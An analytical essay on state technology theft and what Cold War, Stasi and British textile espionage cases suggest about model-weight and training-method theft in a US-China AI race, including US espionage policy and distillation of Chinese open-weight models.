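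The public debate in Washington is mostly about defence. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, former officials asked for more resources to protect American AI companies from spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, also wanted stricter enforcement of chip controls.

The reason for this emphasis is that a US agency would gain little by stealing a weaker model that anyone can download. Lohn (2026) describes American companies as racing to build the most capable AI, and Chinese companies as racing to reach the most users with cheaper, freely available models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use those models widely. If a Chinese company took a large lead and stopped releasing its models, American demand for stolen weights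 would probably rise sharply, so today's lack of known thefts is a poor guide to what Washington would do then.

### What American policy forbids

The United States has long said that it spies for national security but does not steal trade secrets to help its companies. President Obama wrote this distinction into Presidential Policy Directive 28 in January 2014, two months before the Huawei disclosures. The directive allowed American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets through signals intelligence (interception and hacking) only to protect the security of the United States or its allies and partners, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. President Biden replaced most of the directive in 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which kept this rule.

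Obama and Xi Jinping reached a similar understanding in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property when the theft was meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The agreement was a political promise rather than a treaty, and it had no inspections or fixed penalties. American officials said in 2018 that China had broken it.

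Whether these commitments forbid a theft depends on its purpose, not on the kind of file taken. The national security exception would allow the NSA to take a Chinese model's weights to find out whether the model could design cyberweapons, and arguably to use the same weights to defend military networks. The commitments would forbid giving the model to OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. The 2015 understanding does not cover theft by human agents, and the American rule on signals intelligence would not govern an engineer whom the CIA recruited inside a Chinese laboratory, although other rules might.

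### The gap between agencies and laboratories

Even without these rules, American intelligence officers would have trouble getting a stolen training method to people who could use it, because the US government does not build frontier models. In his and Horowitz's assessment of NSPM-11, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes US national security agencies as customers of a technology they "cannot replicate".

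An agency that wanted to share a stolen method would have to choose among competing laboratories or give it to all of them. It would also have to explain the method to engineers, many without security clearances, and risk a new product revealing the theft. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence experts already face heavy bureaucratic hurdles to contacting their counterparts in American industry, because the agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection.

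NSPM-11 creates closer links between US agencies and companies for the purpose of protection. It directs agencies to help willing companies with threat intelligence, staff vetting and data centre security. Those links could carry other information if the policy changed. China's arrangements are looser and broader. ITIF describes a "whole of society" approach in which intelligence officers, companies and students all help acquire foreign technology, so a secret can reach a Chinese company without passing through an agency.

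Delays of this kind lengthen the theft lag. In a hypothetical example, China leads by nine months. The NSA needs three months to steal a training method, officials need six more to decide who may have it, and a laboratory needs another four to train a model with it. The theft lag would be 13 months, so the United States would catch up sooner through its own work. If the NSA instead stole the weights in three months and they were running in a government data centre a month later, the theft lag would be four months and no company would need to be involved.

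NSPM-11 orders a plan for high-security government computing facilities, which could make the second route easier. The United States is therefore better prepared to run a stolen Chinese model for its own purposes than to build on a stolen Chinese method.

### Why the limits might not hold

Jack Goldsmith, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, regards the distinction between security and commerce as "self-serving hairsplitting". Schneier (2014), in *NSA Hacks Huawei*, quotes his view that the Huawei disclosures showed that American complaints about Chinese hacking were hypocritical. His criticism is strongest where one technology serves both purposes. A more capable general model helps both an army and an economy, and NSPM-11 lists "economic security" and "strategic competitiveness" alongside national security as reasons for collecting intelligence on foreign AI.

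A president can also rewrite an executive order without asking Congress, and may do so in secret if the order is classified. The 2015 understanding would do little to restrain a US government that already thinks China has broken it. Western agencies spied on Soviet technology during the Cold War, so American restraint towards Chinese companies cannot be explained by a general refusal to study stolen technology.

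The limits would weaken further if the government started building frontier AI itself. The Washington Times (2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Such a programme would bring engineers, intelligence officers and computers under one authority. Its managers could receive a stolen Chinese method without giving one private company an advantage over others, and could describe the whole project as national security.

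A president could repeal the rule against commercial espionage in a day, but setting up such a programme would take months or longer, because the government would have to hire and clear staff, build secure data centres and get agents or software into a Chinese laboratory. If Washington waited until China was clearly ahead, it would face this delay when it most needed to steal quickly.

### What each government believes about American theft

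Premise 3 is that leakage would limit a Chinese lead as well as an American one. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the United States probably has the skill to attempt a theft and could use stolen weights, but has not shown that it could reliably get them from a well-guarded AI developer. Beliefs about American spying may still matter before anyone tests that ability, because if Beijing expects the NSA to copy any model China builds, it will plan as though its lead were limited, even if the NSA would fail.

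Beijing's accusations are an unreliable guide to what it expects US intelligence to do, because they also serve as propaganda. Its controls on researchers are better evidence because they burden Chinese companies, but officials may be more worried about foreign employers than about foreign spies. The controls also don't show how likely Beijing thinks a theft of model weights would be.

Washington's own estimate could be quite different. Suppose China leads by nine months and a successful American theft would cut that to four. If Beijing thinks the theft has an 80 per cent chance of success, it expects an effective lead of

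$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 9 = 5 \text{ months}$$

If American officials know that their access is poor and put the chance at 20 per cent, they expect a Chinese lead of eight months. Beijing's belief may make it less eager to race for an advantage that it expects to lose. But that belief does not reassure Washington, which would have to base its response to a Chinese lead on what its own spies could obtain.

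## Who stole from whom in the Cold War

Historians know far more about technology theft between the United States and the Soviet bloc than outsiders know about AI theft. Some of the evidence comes from the thieves' own records. A KGB officer passed thousands of Soviet documents to France in 1981, and East Germany's spies left an index of almost everything their informants had delivered. The Soviet bloc took Western technology on an enormous scale and built it into its own products. Western spies also stole valuable secrets, but mainly to defeat Soviet weapons rather than copy them.

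### The atomic bomb

Fewer than one in a thousand employees of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, spied for the Soviet Union. Together they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most important spies were Ted Hall and Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis. Others supplied designs for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and tiny samples of uranium.

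Hall and Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The Soviet Union could not quickly enrich enough uranium for a simpler design, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, because the Western allies had bought up most of the high-grade ore. Having two sources reassured Soviet scientists that the implosion design was not an American trick, and they copied it for their first bomb.

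In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. They tested one in August 1949, so by his estimate spying saved them two or three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, is less sure that it saved any time, because the scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, but he agrees that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but his view is more plausible because checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one.

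The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. Holloway estimates that its development lead was six or seven years and that theft cut the effective lead to about four. Spies delivered the design in 1945, so the remaining gap was mainly due to the time the Soviet Union needed to find uranium, build a reactor to turn it into plutonium, and build a plant to extract the plutonium.

The shorter lead did not obviously make the world safer. Stalin at first refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. He had other reasons, including the Communist victory in China, but his decision is a reason not to assume that narrowing a gap through theft prevents wars.

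### The Farewell documents

In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect foreign science and technology. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated what they collected, photographed about 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* reports that the documents named more than 200 Line X officers and provided over 100 leads to people they had recruited. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981.

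Four years later, the US Office of the Secretary of Defense published a detailed account of the Soviet effort, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It names no author, but the CIA almost certainly wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, where he told the recipient of a copy that the graphics and style might look familiar.

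The 1985 report describes how the Soviet Union ordered Western technology. Weapons designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials, VPK. The commission set a maximum price for each item and chose who would acquire it. It could call on the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), allied East European services, the trade ministry or scientific organisations. Between 1976 and 1980, these collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. Soviet military projects used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents.

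| Western material | Soviet use | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on F-14, F-15 and F-18 fighter radars | radars for four Soviet fighters | KGB and GRU |
| Documents on the US space shuttle | a reusable spacecraft | KGB |
| Design of a steam catapult | launching aircraft from a new carrier | GRU |
| Equipment for making printed circuit boards | copies for missile, armour and radar factories | trade ministry |
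| Material from an international radar conference | a radar for detecting aircraft | GRU |

Soviet officials estimated that the F-18 documents had saved five years of development and more than a thousand person-years of research. In 1977, Carter administration officials justified cancelling the B-1 bomber partly by citing Soviet progress in airborne radar. *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S.* (Weisskopf, 1985) reported that Soviet technicians were adapting American radar designs at the time.

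The value of the whole programme is harder to estimate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* reports KGB defectors' claims that Line X officers boasted of bringing in more than the KGB's entire annual budget. But the commission recorded savings of only 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, and it reserved about half a billion rubles a year for acquisitions, or 2.5 billion in total. This does not prove that the programme lost money, because the commission may not have spent the whole fund and the savings left out capital costs. The Office of the Secretary of Defense considers the savings estimates conservative, though it acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings.

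According to the 1985 report, Western technology shortened many Soviet research projects by two to five years. The Soviet Union got better weapons and spent less on research, but the basic time needed to bring an advanced weapon into service stayed about the same.

Once the Americans had the KGB's list of wanted technology, Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, proposed supplying Line X with products that would pass inspection and fail later. By his account, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants. He writes that the Soviets never detected the operation. Because the idea was his, his claims of success need independent support, but any country that relies on stolen designs risks this kind of sabotage.

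### East German industrial espionage

The best measurement of what stolen technology does for an economy comes from East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran a network of informants in West German companies and universities, and East German companies could request material from it. In November 1986, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Stasi sources delivered manufacturing information, a sample chip and the technology itself during 1988.

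Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the Stasi's index of these deliveries to estimate their economic effect between 1970 and 1989. Their 2017 working paper describes the data and method at length. The index held 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and keywords. They matched the 2,000 most common keywords to industries, which let them assign 151,627 items to at least one of 16 sectors. About 100,000 of these items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

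For each sector, they estimated total factor productivity in both Germanies. This is a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when technology improves. They then tested whether a larger inflow of stolen information over three years led to a smaller productivity gap over the next three. In simplified form, the equation is

$$\Delta \ln\left(\frac{A_W}{A_E}\right) = \rho \, \frac{S}{Y} + \text{controls}$$

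where $A_W$ and $A_E$ are productivity in West and East Germany, $S$ is the number of stolen items about the sector, and $Y$ is the sector's output in East Germany. If ρ is negative, spying narrowed the gap. The controls allow for patent applications in each country, the size of the gap at the start, lasting differences between sectors, and events that affected every sector in a particular year. In the working paper, ρ was −0.049. A sector that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, which is one standard deviation, therefore saw the gap shrink by about 7 per cent over three years.

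This result could be misleading if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson checked this by looking at information from informants who were already active in 1970, since the Stasi could not have placed them with later developments in mind. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, probably in many cases because they had retired or changed jobs. Both checks gave a larger effect than the original estimate. They also compared West Germany's productivity with that of 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's information, and found that the thefts had no clear effect on any of those gaps.

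These tests make it likely that the thefts raised East German productivity, but the size of the effect is less certain. The data cover only 16 sectors, researchers had to reconstruct East German output from the records of a planned economy, and the estimate changed considerably between the working paper and the published article. The published article concludes that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) presents the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent relative to West Germany, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The working paper's estimates were less than half as large, at about 6 per cent and 4.6 billion euros.

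Even the larger effect left East Germany far behind. In the working paper's data, its average productivity in 1989 was about 35 per cent of West Germany's. If the published estimate is right, it would have been about 30 per cent without spying. In electronics, where the Stasi stole most, West German productivity rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates it would have reached 6.6 times without the thefts.

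A small part of what the Stasi collected accounted for most of the benefit. From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded many of the items and rated only 2.8 per cent of those "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the two-thirds rated "average" had no detectable effect. But items with low grades also seemed to help, so the evaluators may have misjudged some of them.

Stolen information also helped industries more when they were already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, each item had about six times the effect it had in the quarter with the second-largest gap. In the quarter with the largest gap, the effect was too small to detect. Glitz and Meyersson infer that engineers need to be fairly advanced to use another country's methods. They also found that East German industries filed fewer patents when they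 received more stolen information.

### What the West took from the East

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed aircraft radars at a Moscow institute, was one of the CIA's most valuable Cold War sources. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes how he gave the agency formulas, diagrams and specifications for Soviet radars and weapons, often before the systems were in service. When he first met his case officer, on New Year's Day 1979, he handed over 91 pages of notes. That May, American military officials said his information had saved them up to five years of research and development.

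That is as much as the Soviets claimed for the F-18 documents, but the Americans used the information differently. A country that knows how an enemy radar works can design aircraft and jamming equipment to defeat it, and can stop spending money on defences against weapons that do not exist. According to The Washington Times (2015), Tolkachev's reports showed how far behind Soviet weapons development was, which helped Reagan negotiate arms agreements with confidence. A first-hand account published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, describes some of the material going directly from the CIA to Air Force intelligence. None of these accounts mentions an American company building a Soviet radar. Since Soviet designers had borrowed from the F-18, some of the technology in the material Tolkachev sent to Washington may have been American in origin.

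Each side studied equipment captured from the other. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* records that the Soviets obtained a large amount of hardware and data from Western aircraft downed or captured in Vietnam and elsewhere. They used some of it to develop countermeasures, but seem to have studied Western aircraft mainly to acquire the technology. The United States flew Soviet-built MiG fighters to find their weaknesses and train its pilots. When the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected to Japan in a MiG-25 in 1976, American specialists took the aircraft apart and learned that it was less capable than they had feared.

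Americans built on Soviet science in at least one important case. In the 1970s, Lockheed engineers designing the first stealth aircraft used the work of the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev to calculate how an aircraft's shape reflects radar waves. They did not need spies to get it, because Ufimtsev had published it openly in Moscow in 1962.

Western files are less complete than the Stasi's, and Royden's account relies on CIA records that remain classified, so some Western thefts are probably still unknown. But a large programme of copying would have been hard to hide for decades, because the copies would have turned up in Western factories and armies. Glitz and Meyersson looked for West German industrial espionage in the East and found no evidence of it on any meaningful scale. They describe the movement of technology between the two Germanies as "overwhelmingly a one-way street".

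### Why the technology flowed mainly east

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet bloc was behind and had less worth copying. In the early 1970s Soviet computers and microelectronics trailed Western ones by more than a decade, according to Weiss. The West also refused to sell its best technology. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) kept a list of goods and data that the United States and its allies agreed not to export to Communist countries. In 1974 President Nixon approved new limits that allowed sales of somewhat more powerful computers but prohibited sales of the largest. Soviet engineers then had to design the largest computers themselves or get help from Line X. East Germany likewise relied more on espionage as the embargo tightened.

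The lag does not explain everything. In tanks and artillery, the Soviet Union was roughly equal to the West or slightly ahead, yet the ministry responsible for armour was among those that gained most from Western technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concludes that the ministry was using the technology to improve a capability that was already at least as good as the West's. This suggests that the Soviets took whatever was useful, even in fields where they did not need to catch up. The evidence is not conclusive, because the ministry also made electronic and optical equipment, in which it may have been behind.

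They could do so partly because so much was easy to get. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents they acquired each year were unclassified. NASA documents were their most important unclassified source on aerospace, and the American government's technical information service supplied reports on weapons. Soviet visitors also took advantage of the improved relations of the 1970s. Weiss recalls that about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up samples of metal.

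Open sources supplied most of the material by volume, but much less of the value. Scientific bodies that worked mainly in the open met about 20 per cent of the requests that the Soviets fully satisfied, but provided only about 5 per cent of the most significant acquisitions, while Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 90 per cent. These figures slightly understate the importance of open sources, because intelligence officers used them too. Soviet officials ranked material that the GRU and KGB collected from public conferences among their best finds.

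Soviet secrecy hindered even people who wanted to help the other side. Hall walked up to a Soviet representative in New York and offered his services. Tolkachev spent hours searching Moscow for cars with American diplomatic plates, and first handed the CIA a note in January 1977. The agency turned down or ignored several approaches because it feared a KGB trap, and did not meet him for almost two years. Foreigners could not simply attend a conference or visit the factory to talk to a Soviet radar engineer.

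The Eastern countries were also better organised to use what they stole. Their engineers could order a particular chip or document, and the state owned the factories that would copy it. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a Soviet state committee first tried to obtain technology legally and used spies if that failed. A declassified assessment held by the National Archives describes the effort as highly centralised under the top political leadership. The CIA also gave Tolkachev lists of questions, but these were for military analysts, and the agency had no list of orders from American manufacturers.

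Weak Western counterintelligence made the thefts easier. On the Manhattan Project, the FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies but distrusted each other. The project's director, Leslie Groves, worried more about leaks to Congress than about spies. In the early 1970s, US intelligence had no instructions to collect information on Soviet technology theft. Some officials suspected a coordinated campaign, but their colleagues told them there was no evidence and no interest.

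The Farewell documents changed this, and NATO governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss says that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. This did not stop East Germany, which had its own network. The Stasi's index shows that deliveries to East Germany roughly doubled between 1982 and 1988, when they reached a record 15,658.

### What carries over to AI

As in the Cold War, the United States is the more open country and, for now, the leader, so we cannot tell from the Cold War whether openness or technological lead matters more. But China is far less isolated than the Soviet bloc was. It trades heavily with the West, its scientists publish in the same journals as Western scientists, and some of its AI models have open weights. An American engineer can therefore learn much more about Chinese AI from public sources than a Western engineer could learn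 about Soviet computers.

The East German results suggest that Chinese companies would gain more from stolen methods than the Stasi's customers did. The thefts helped most where the gap was small, and Chinese AI developers are usually months behind the leaders, not a decade. The grading of items also shows that a few documents out of thousands provided most of the benefit, so a count of thefts from AI laboratories would be a poor measure of the harm unless it also recorded what the thieves took.

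Model weights, unlike anything the Soviets stole, can be used by any thief with enough chips. A country that took the design of a bomb or a radar still had to build reactors, find materials or learn to manufacture precise parts. The theft lag for weights could therefore be much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed for the bomb. Algorithmic secrets are closer to the Cold War cases, because a thief must still train a model to use them. A developer could deceive thieves of either kind by planting flawed methods in its files or hiding a fault in a decoy model, which the thief might not find even after extensive testing.

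The difference between weights and blueprints could also help the United States if China took the lead. Western agencies were better at intercepting signals than at recruiting informants in the East, and companies could not easily learn how to manufacture something from intercepted messages. Hackers might take a model's weights without recruiting anyone. The one-way flow of the Cold War is therefore good evidence that closed societies can protect their people and factories, but much weaker evidence that they can protect model weights.

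## Whether theft follows the leader or the weaker security

In the Cold War, the side with the better technology was also easier to steal from, so the direction of theft has two possible explanations. One is that followers steal from leaders because leaders have something worth stealing. The other is that secrets leak from whichever country has weaker security, which here includes how freely people, documents and products move. ITIF gives both reasons for China's thefts from American companies, which have done much of the United States' defence research and depend on talent that moves freely.

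The explanations agree about the present but not about what would happen if China took the lead.

### Four factors behind the flow

How much technology country A loses to country B through theft depends on:

- V, the value to B of what A has, B lacks and B cannot get lawfully;
- X, the exposure of A's secrets;
- C, B's capacity to steal, including its spies, hackers, recruiters and willingness to use them;
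- U, B's ability to use what it takes.

If any of these is zero, B gains nothing, so it makes sense to multiply them:

$$F_{A \to B} = V_A \, X_A \, C_B \, U_B$$

The units are arbitrary, but the formula can show why counting thefts is not enough to determine their cause. In this invented example, C and U equal 1 for both countries.

| | Position matters more | Security matters more |
|---|---|---|
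| Value of US secrets to China | 8 | 3 |
| Value of Chinese secrets to the US | 1 | 2 |
| US exposure | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chinese exposure | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flow to China today | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Flow to the US today | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flow to China if the values swap | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Flow to the US if the values swap | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Both columns give a ratio of 12 to 1 in China's favour today, so even a complete list of thefts in both directions would not show which column is right. A Chinese lead would show this, because it would swap the two values and leave exposure unchanged. The United States would then gain more than five times what it loses in the left column, while China would still gain more than five times what it loses in the right column.

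Capacity and use can skew the flow just as exposure does, and they need not change when the lead does. All three therefore fit into one number:

$$k = \frac{X_{US} \, C_{CN} \, U_{CN}}{X_{CN} \, C_{US} \, U_{US}}$$

The net flow reverses when Chinese secrets are worth more than k times as much as American ones. In the table, k is 1.5 on the left and 8 on the right. The direction of theft therefore depends on both position and security, and the useful question is how large k is. Past cases in which the more porous country was behind, or in which two countries were about equally porous, give some idea of its size.

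### American copying of British textile machinery

The young United States was far behind Britain in textiles and at least as open, yet the technology went almost entirely to America. If openness alone determined the direction of theft, the two countries would have stolen from each other about equally.

Britain tried hard to keep its industrial technology from leaving the country. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists a series of laws, the earliest from 1695, that restricted the export of industrial equipment and the emigration of people who knew how to make or run it. *The Spies Who Launched America's Industrial Revolution* (Klein, 2019) adds that foreigners who recruited British textile workers risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Thomas Digges, an American who printed 1,000 copies of Alexander Hamilton's report on manufacturing to attract such workers to the United States, went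 to jail repeatedly.

Britain's textile secrets mostly left the country with people who had memorised them. Samuel Slater, who had supervised a mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, memorised their design and sailed for America in 1789 disguised as a farmhand. American bounties for textile technology had attracted him, according to the National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City*. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British factories whose owners had topped the walls with spikes and broken glass. The owners let him in because he had good letters of reference. The British navy stopped his ship during the War of 1812 and searched his luggage twice, but found nothing because he had memorised the design of the power loom.

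Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, judges the British bans largely ineffective. Most new British technologies were in use abroad within a decade. In 1787, British customs officers foiled a plan by the American Tench Coxe to smuggle out drawings of Arkwright's machine, but Coxe had models of it within a year. Getting the information was often easier than using it. U in the formula was low because American manufacturers were short of skilled labour and capital. As a result, in 1800, a decade after Slater opened his mill, American mills had about 2,000 cotton spindles and British mills had 3.3 million.

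France took British technology in the same period. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, an English exile, spent decades obtaining samples, tools and experienced workers for the French government. A monarchy and a republic both stole from Britain, the technological leader, which makes it less likely that theft depends on a society being closed and state-directed.

The flow of technology also reversed when the Americans moved ahead in a field. By the 1850s American gunmakers used specialised machines and interchangeable parts, while British gunsmiths still fitted parts by hand. In 1853 the British government sent several industrialists to the United States to look. One of them, the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth, visited factories in more than 15 cities. A parliamentary committee then recommended building an armoury on the American model and equipping it with American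 machinery. Jeremy's *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* explains that in cotton, too, American inventors eventually offered their improvements to European manufacturers.

This is good evidence that a country's lead can explain which way technology flows. But the British did not need to steal, because American manufacturers showed visitors round and sold them the machines, whereas Britain had refused to sell its own. How much technology is stolen depends on whether the leader will share it. A Chinese laboratory with a decisive lead would probably refuse to share, as Parliament did.

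Britain's failure also does not show that China's controls on its AI staff would fail, because Britain relied heavily on emigrants' honesty. Samuel Mearbeck, for example, got out with his cutlery tools by swearing a false oath. A modern state with passports, digital records and cameras can enforce an exit ban much more reliably, so the British laws may have lowered X far less than similar Chinese rules do today.

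### Fields that China already leads

Batteries are a more recent test. The Chinese company CATL had 37 per cent of the world market for electric-vehicle batteries in November 2024, according to ip fray's *World’s top EV battery maker CATL files fresh infringement lawsuit*, and its closest competitors included two other Chinese companies. If theft simply followed the leader, foreign manufacturers should be stealing from CATL, but no such theft seems to have become public.

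Several public disputes involve technology moving into China instead. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Klaus Pflugbeil and Yilong Shao, who ran a China-based business selling battery-manufacturing technology, with a conspiracy involving an American carmaker's trade secrets. Caixin's *Korean, Japanese Battery-Makers Launch Legal Offensive Against Chinese Rivals’ Global Ambitions* (2025) reports that a patent company set up by LG and Panasonic won injunctions in Germany against subsidiaries of Sunwoda, a Chinese manufacturer. The German case suggests that Chinese companies still want foreign inventions in an industry they dominate, although it is not about leakage, since patents are public.

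The battery record is weaker evidence for the security explanation than it first appears, because market share is a poor measure of V. A country can make most of the world's batteries and still lack a particular machine or process, and a thief looks for the process. Foreigners can also learn from CATL lawfully. They can buy its batteries and take them apart, and it has a factory in Thuringia, Germany, outside the reach of Chinese exit controls.

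Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are closer to a case of China holding a lead it refuses to share. China restricts their export and uses access to them as a bargaining chip. China says foreigners do steal from it. Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026) reports that a foreign metals company used a Chinese employee to bribe Cheng, the deputy general manager of a rare-earth company, who handed over seven classified items about reserves, quantities and prices. Cheng was sentenced to eleven and a half years in prison, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese spy agency says foreign agents targeting rare earth and food technology*. Mining Weekly's *China spy agency accuses foreign agents of stealing rare earths* reports a further accusation, that foreign agents tried to mail controlled materials out of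 China.

Strict secrecy laws did not protect a Chinese company whose information foreigners wanted. This supports the view that theft follows the leader rather than the weaker security, although the only source is China's Ministry of State Security, which did not name the countries involved. The foreigners took prices and materials, not methods. One bribed manager can supply reserve figures, which fit on a sheet of paper, but explaining an AI training method may take several engineers.

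The same ministry described a former engineer at a Chinese chip company who gave core production processes to a foreign organisation. China trails in advanced chips, so this is a theft from a follower. The case could still fit the explanation that theft follows the leader if the company was ahead in some narrow process, but it shows that a country's overall rank is weak evidence about any one secret.

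The absence of battery cases is also weak evidence because China publishes so little. In 2024 a Shanghai court released a summary of a conviction under a recent provision on stealing trade secrets for foreign entities, without naming the companies. SLW believes it was the city's first conviction under that provision (*Conviction Under China's Version of the Economic Espionage Act*). Beijing seems to expect more such cases. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed trade, investment and entry restrictions on foreign entities whose theft of Chinese trade secrets threatens national interests (Yin 2026, *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets*). Beijing may want these rules because China has more secrets worth stealing. But the draft appeared a week after Washington sanctioned five Chinese entities over the Google thefts, so Beijing may mainly have wanted a way to retaliate.

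### Theft between companies in the same country

Companies in one country share a legal system and a labour market, so differences in national openness cannot explain theft between them. CATL's known disputes of this kind are with Chinese rivals. It sued Hive Energy Technology, then the world's tenth-largest battery maker, for infringing its trade secrets, and Hive paid 5 million yuan in 2022 to settle. CATL had already sued nine former employees, according to Conventus Law's *A Review of China’s Leading Battery Maker’s Suits Against Former Employees*. It later demanded more than 100 million yuan from another Chinese company, Hithium, for unfair competition, according to Yicai Global's *Hithium Energy Exec Is Detained as Patent Dispute With CATL Rumbles On*.

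Smaller companies taking from the largest one is what we would expect if theft follows the leader, though large companies can also afford more lawsuits. The cases also provide evidence about security, since CATL's secrets seem to reach companies that can hire its engineers, and those companies are mostly Chinese. Exposure therefore depends on the pair of companies rather than the country. It is high between CATL and Hive and may be low between CATL and an American manufacturer. State control over foreign travel and investment does not stop an engineer from changing jobs within China, so it can protect all Chinese companies from foreigners while leaving them nearly as exposed to one another as American companies are.

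The position explanation fits American AI laboratories less well. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to get its secrets, but OpenAI was the older and better-known company and was not obviously behind. OpenAI denied the accusation. If it had any merit, a leader may steal too, because a competitor that is behind overall can still have a useful technique. This is why the value of the follower's secrets is never zero in the table above.

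Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that American companies have also distilled one another's models, but gives no examples. There is no comparable public record of covert distillation among Chinese laboratories. They have little need for it, since many of them publish their models.

### Chinese models that anyone may download

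Much Chinese AI already reaches the United States through open-weight models. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, though it trailed Fable on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. After reports that the White House might ban Chinese models, nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios asking them not to cut off access.

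The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* names the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among the signatories. The signatories use Chinese models because the models are cheap, capable and free to build on, and they wanted targeted safeguards rather than a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and force the rest to pay Anthropic. A White House official said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban.

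Larger companies had similar worries. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Replit, Meta and Microsoft had signed an open letter defending open-weight models, and OpenAI signed it later.

Nobody has measured American dependence on these models well. A letter released by Senator Cotton's office repeats another report's estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build applications on them, which seems very high for startups in general. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites usage figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. In early September, Chinese models had led American ones there for 19 weeks in a row, and four of the five most used models were Chinese. But OpenRouter has customers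 worldwide, and its figures exclude usage bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures support only the weaker claim that many American developers use Chinese models and would miss them.

Beijing treats this traffic as proof of a double standard. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said it understood that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models in their research and training. It named no company and offered no evidence. By September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry was saying that some American companies had disclosed the practice themselves, but it still named none. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that in July the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread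 in both countries.

The claim about American companies is easy to believe, since American developers openly build on Chinese models, but it does not establish that leakage runs both ways. Moonshot chose to publish K3's weights, whereas Anthropic tries to keep Chinese companies from using Claude. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes an American policy that makes a similar distinction. Officials accept authorised or small-scale distillation, but call it theft when a company uses fraudulent accounts or breaks a provider's terms on an industrial scale. This policy suits American companies, which publish fewer of their best models, but there is a real difference between taking what somebody offers and taking what they withhold.

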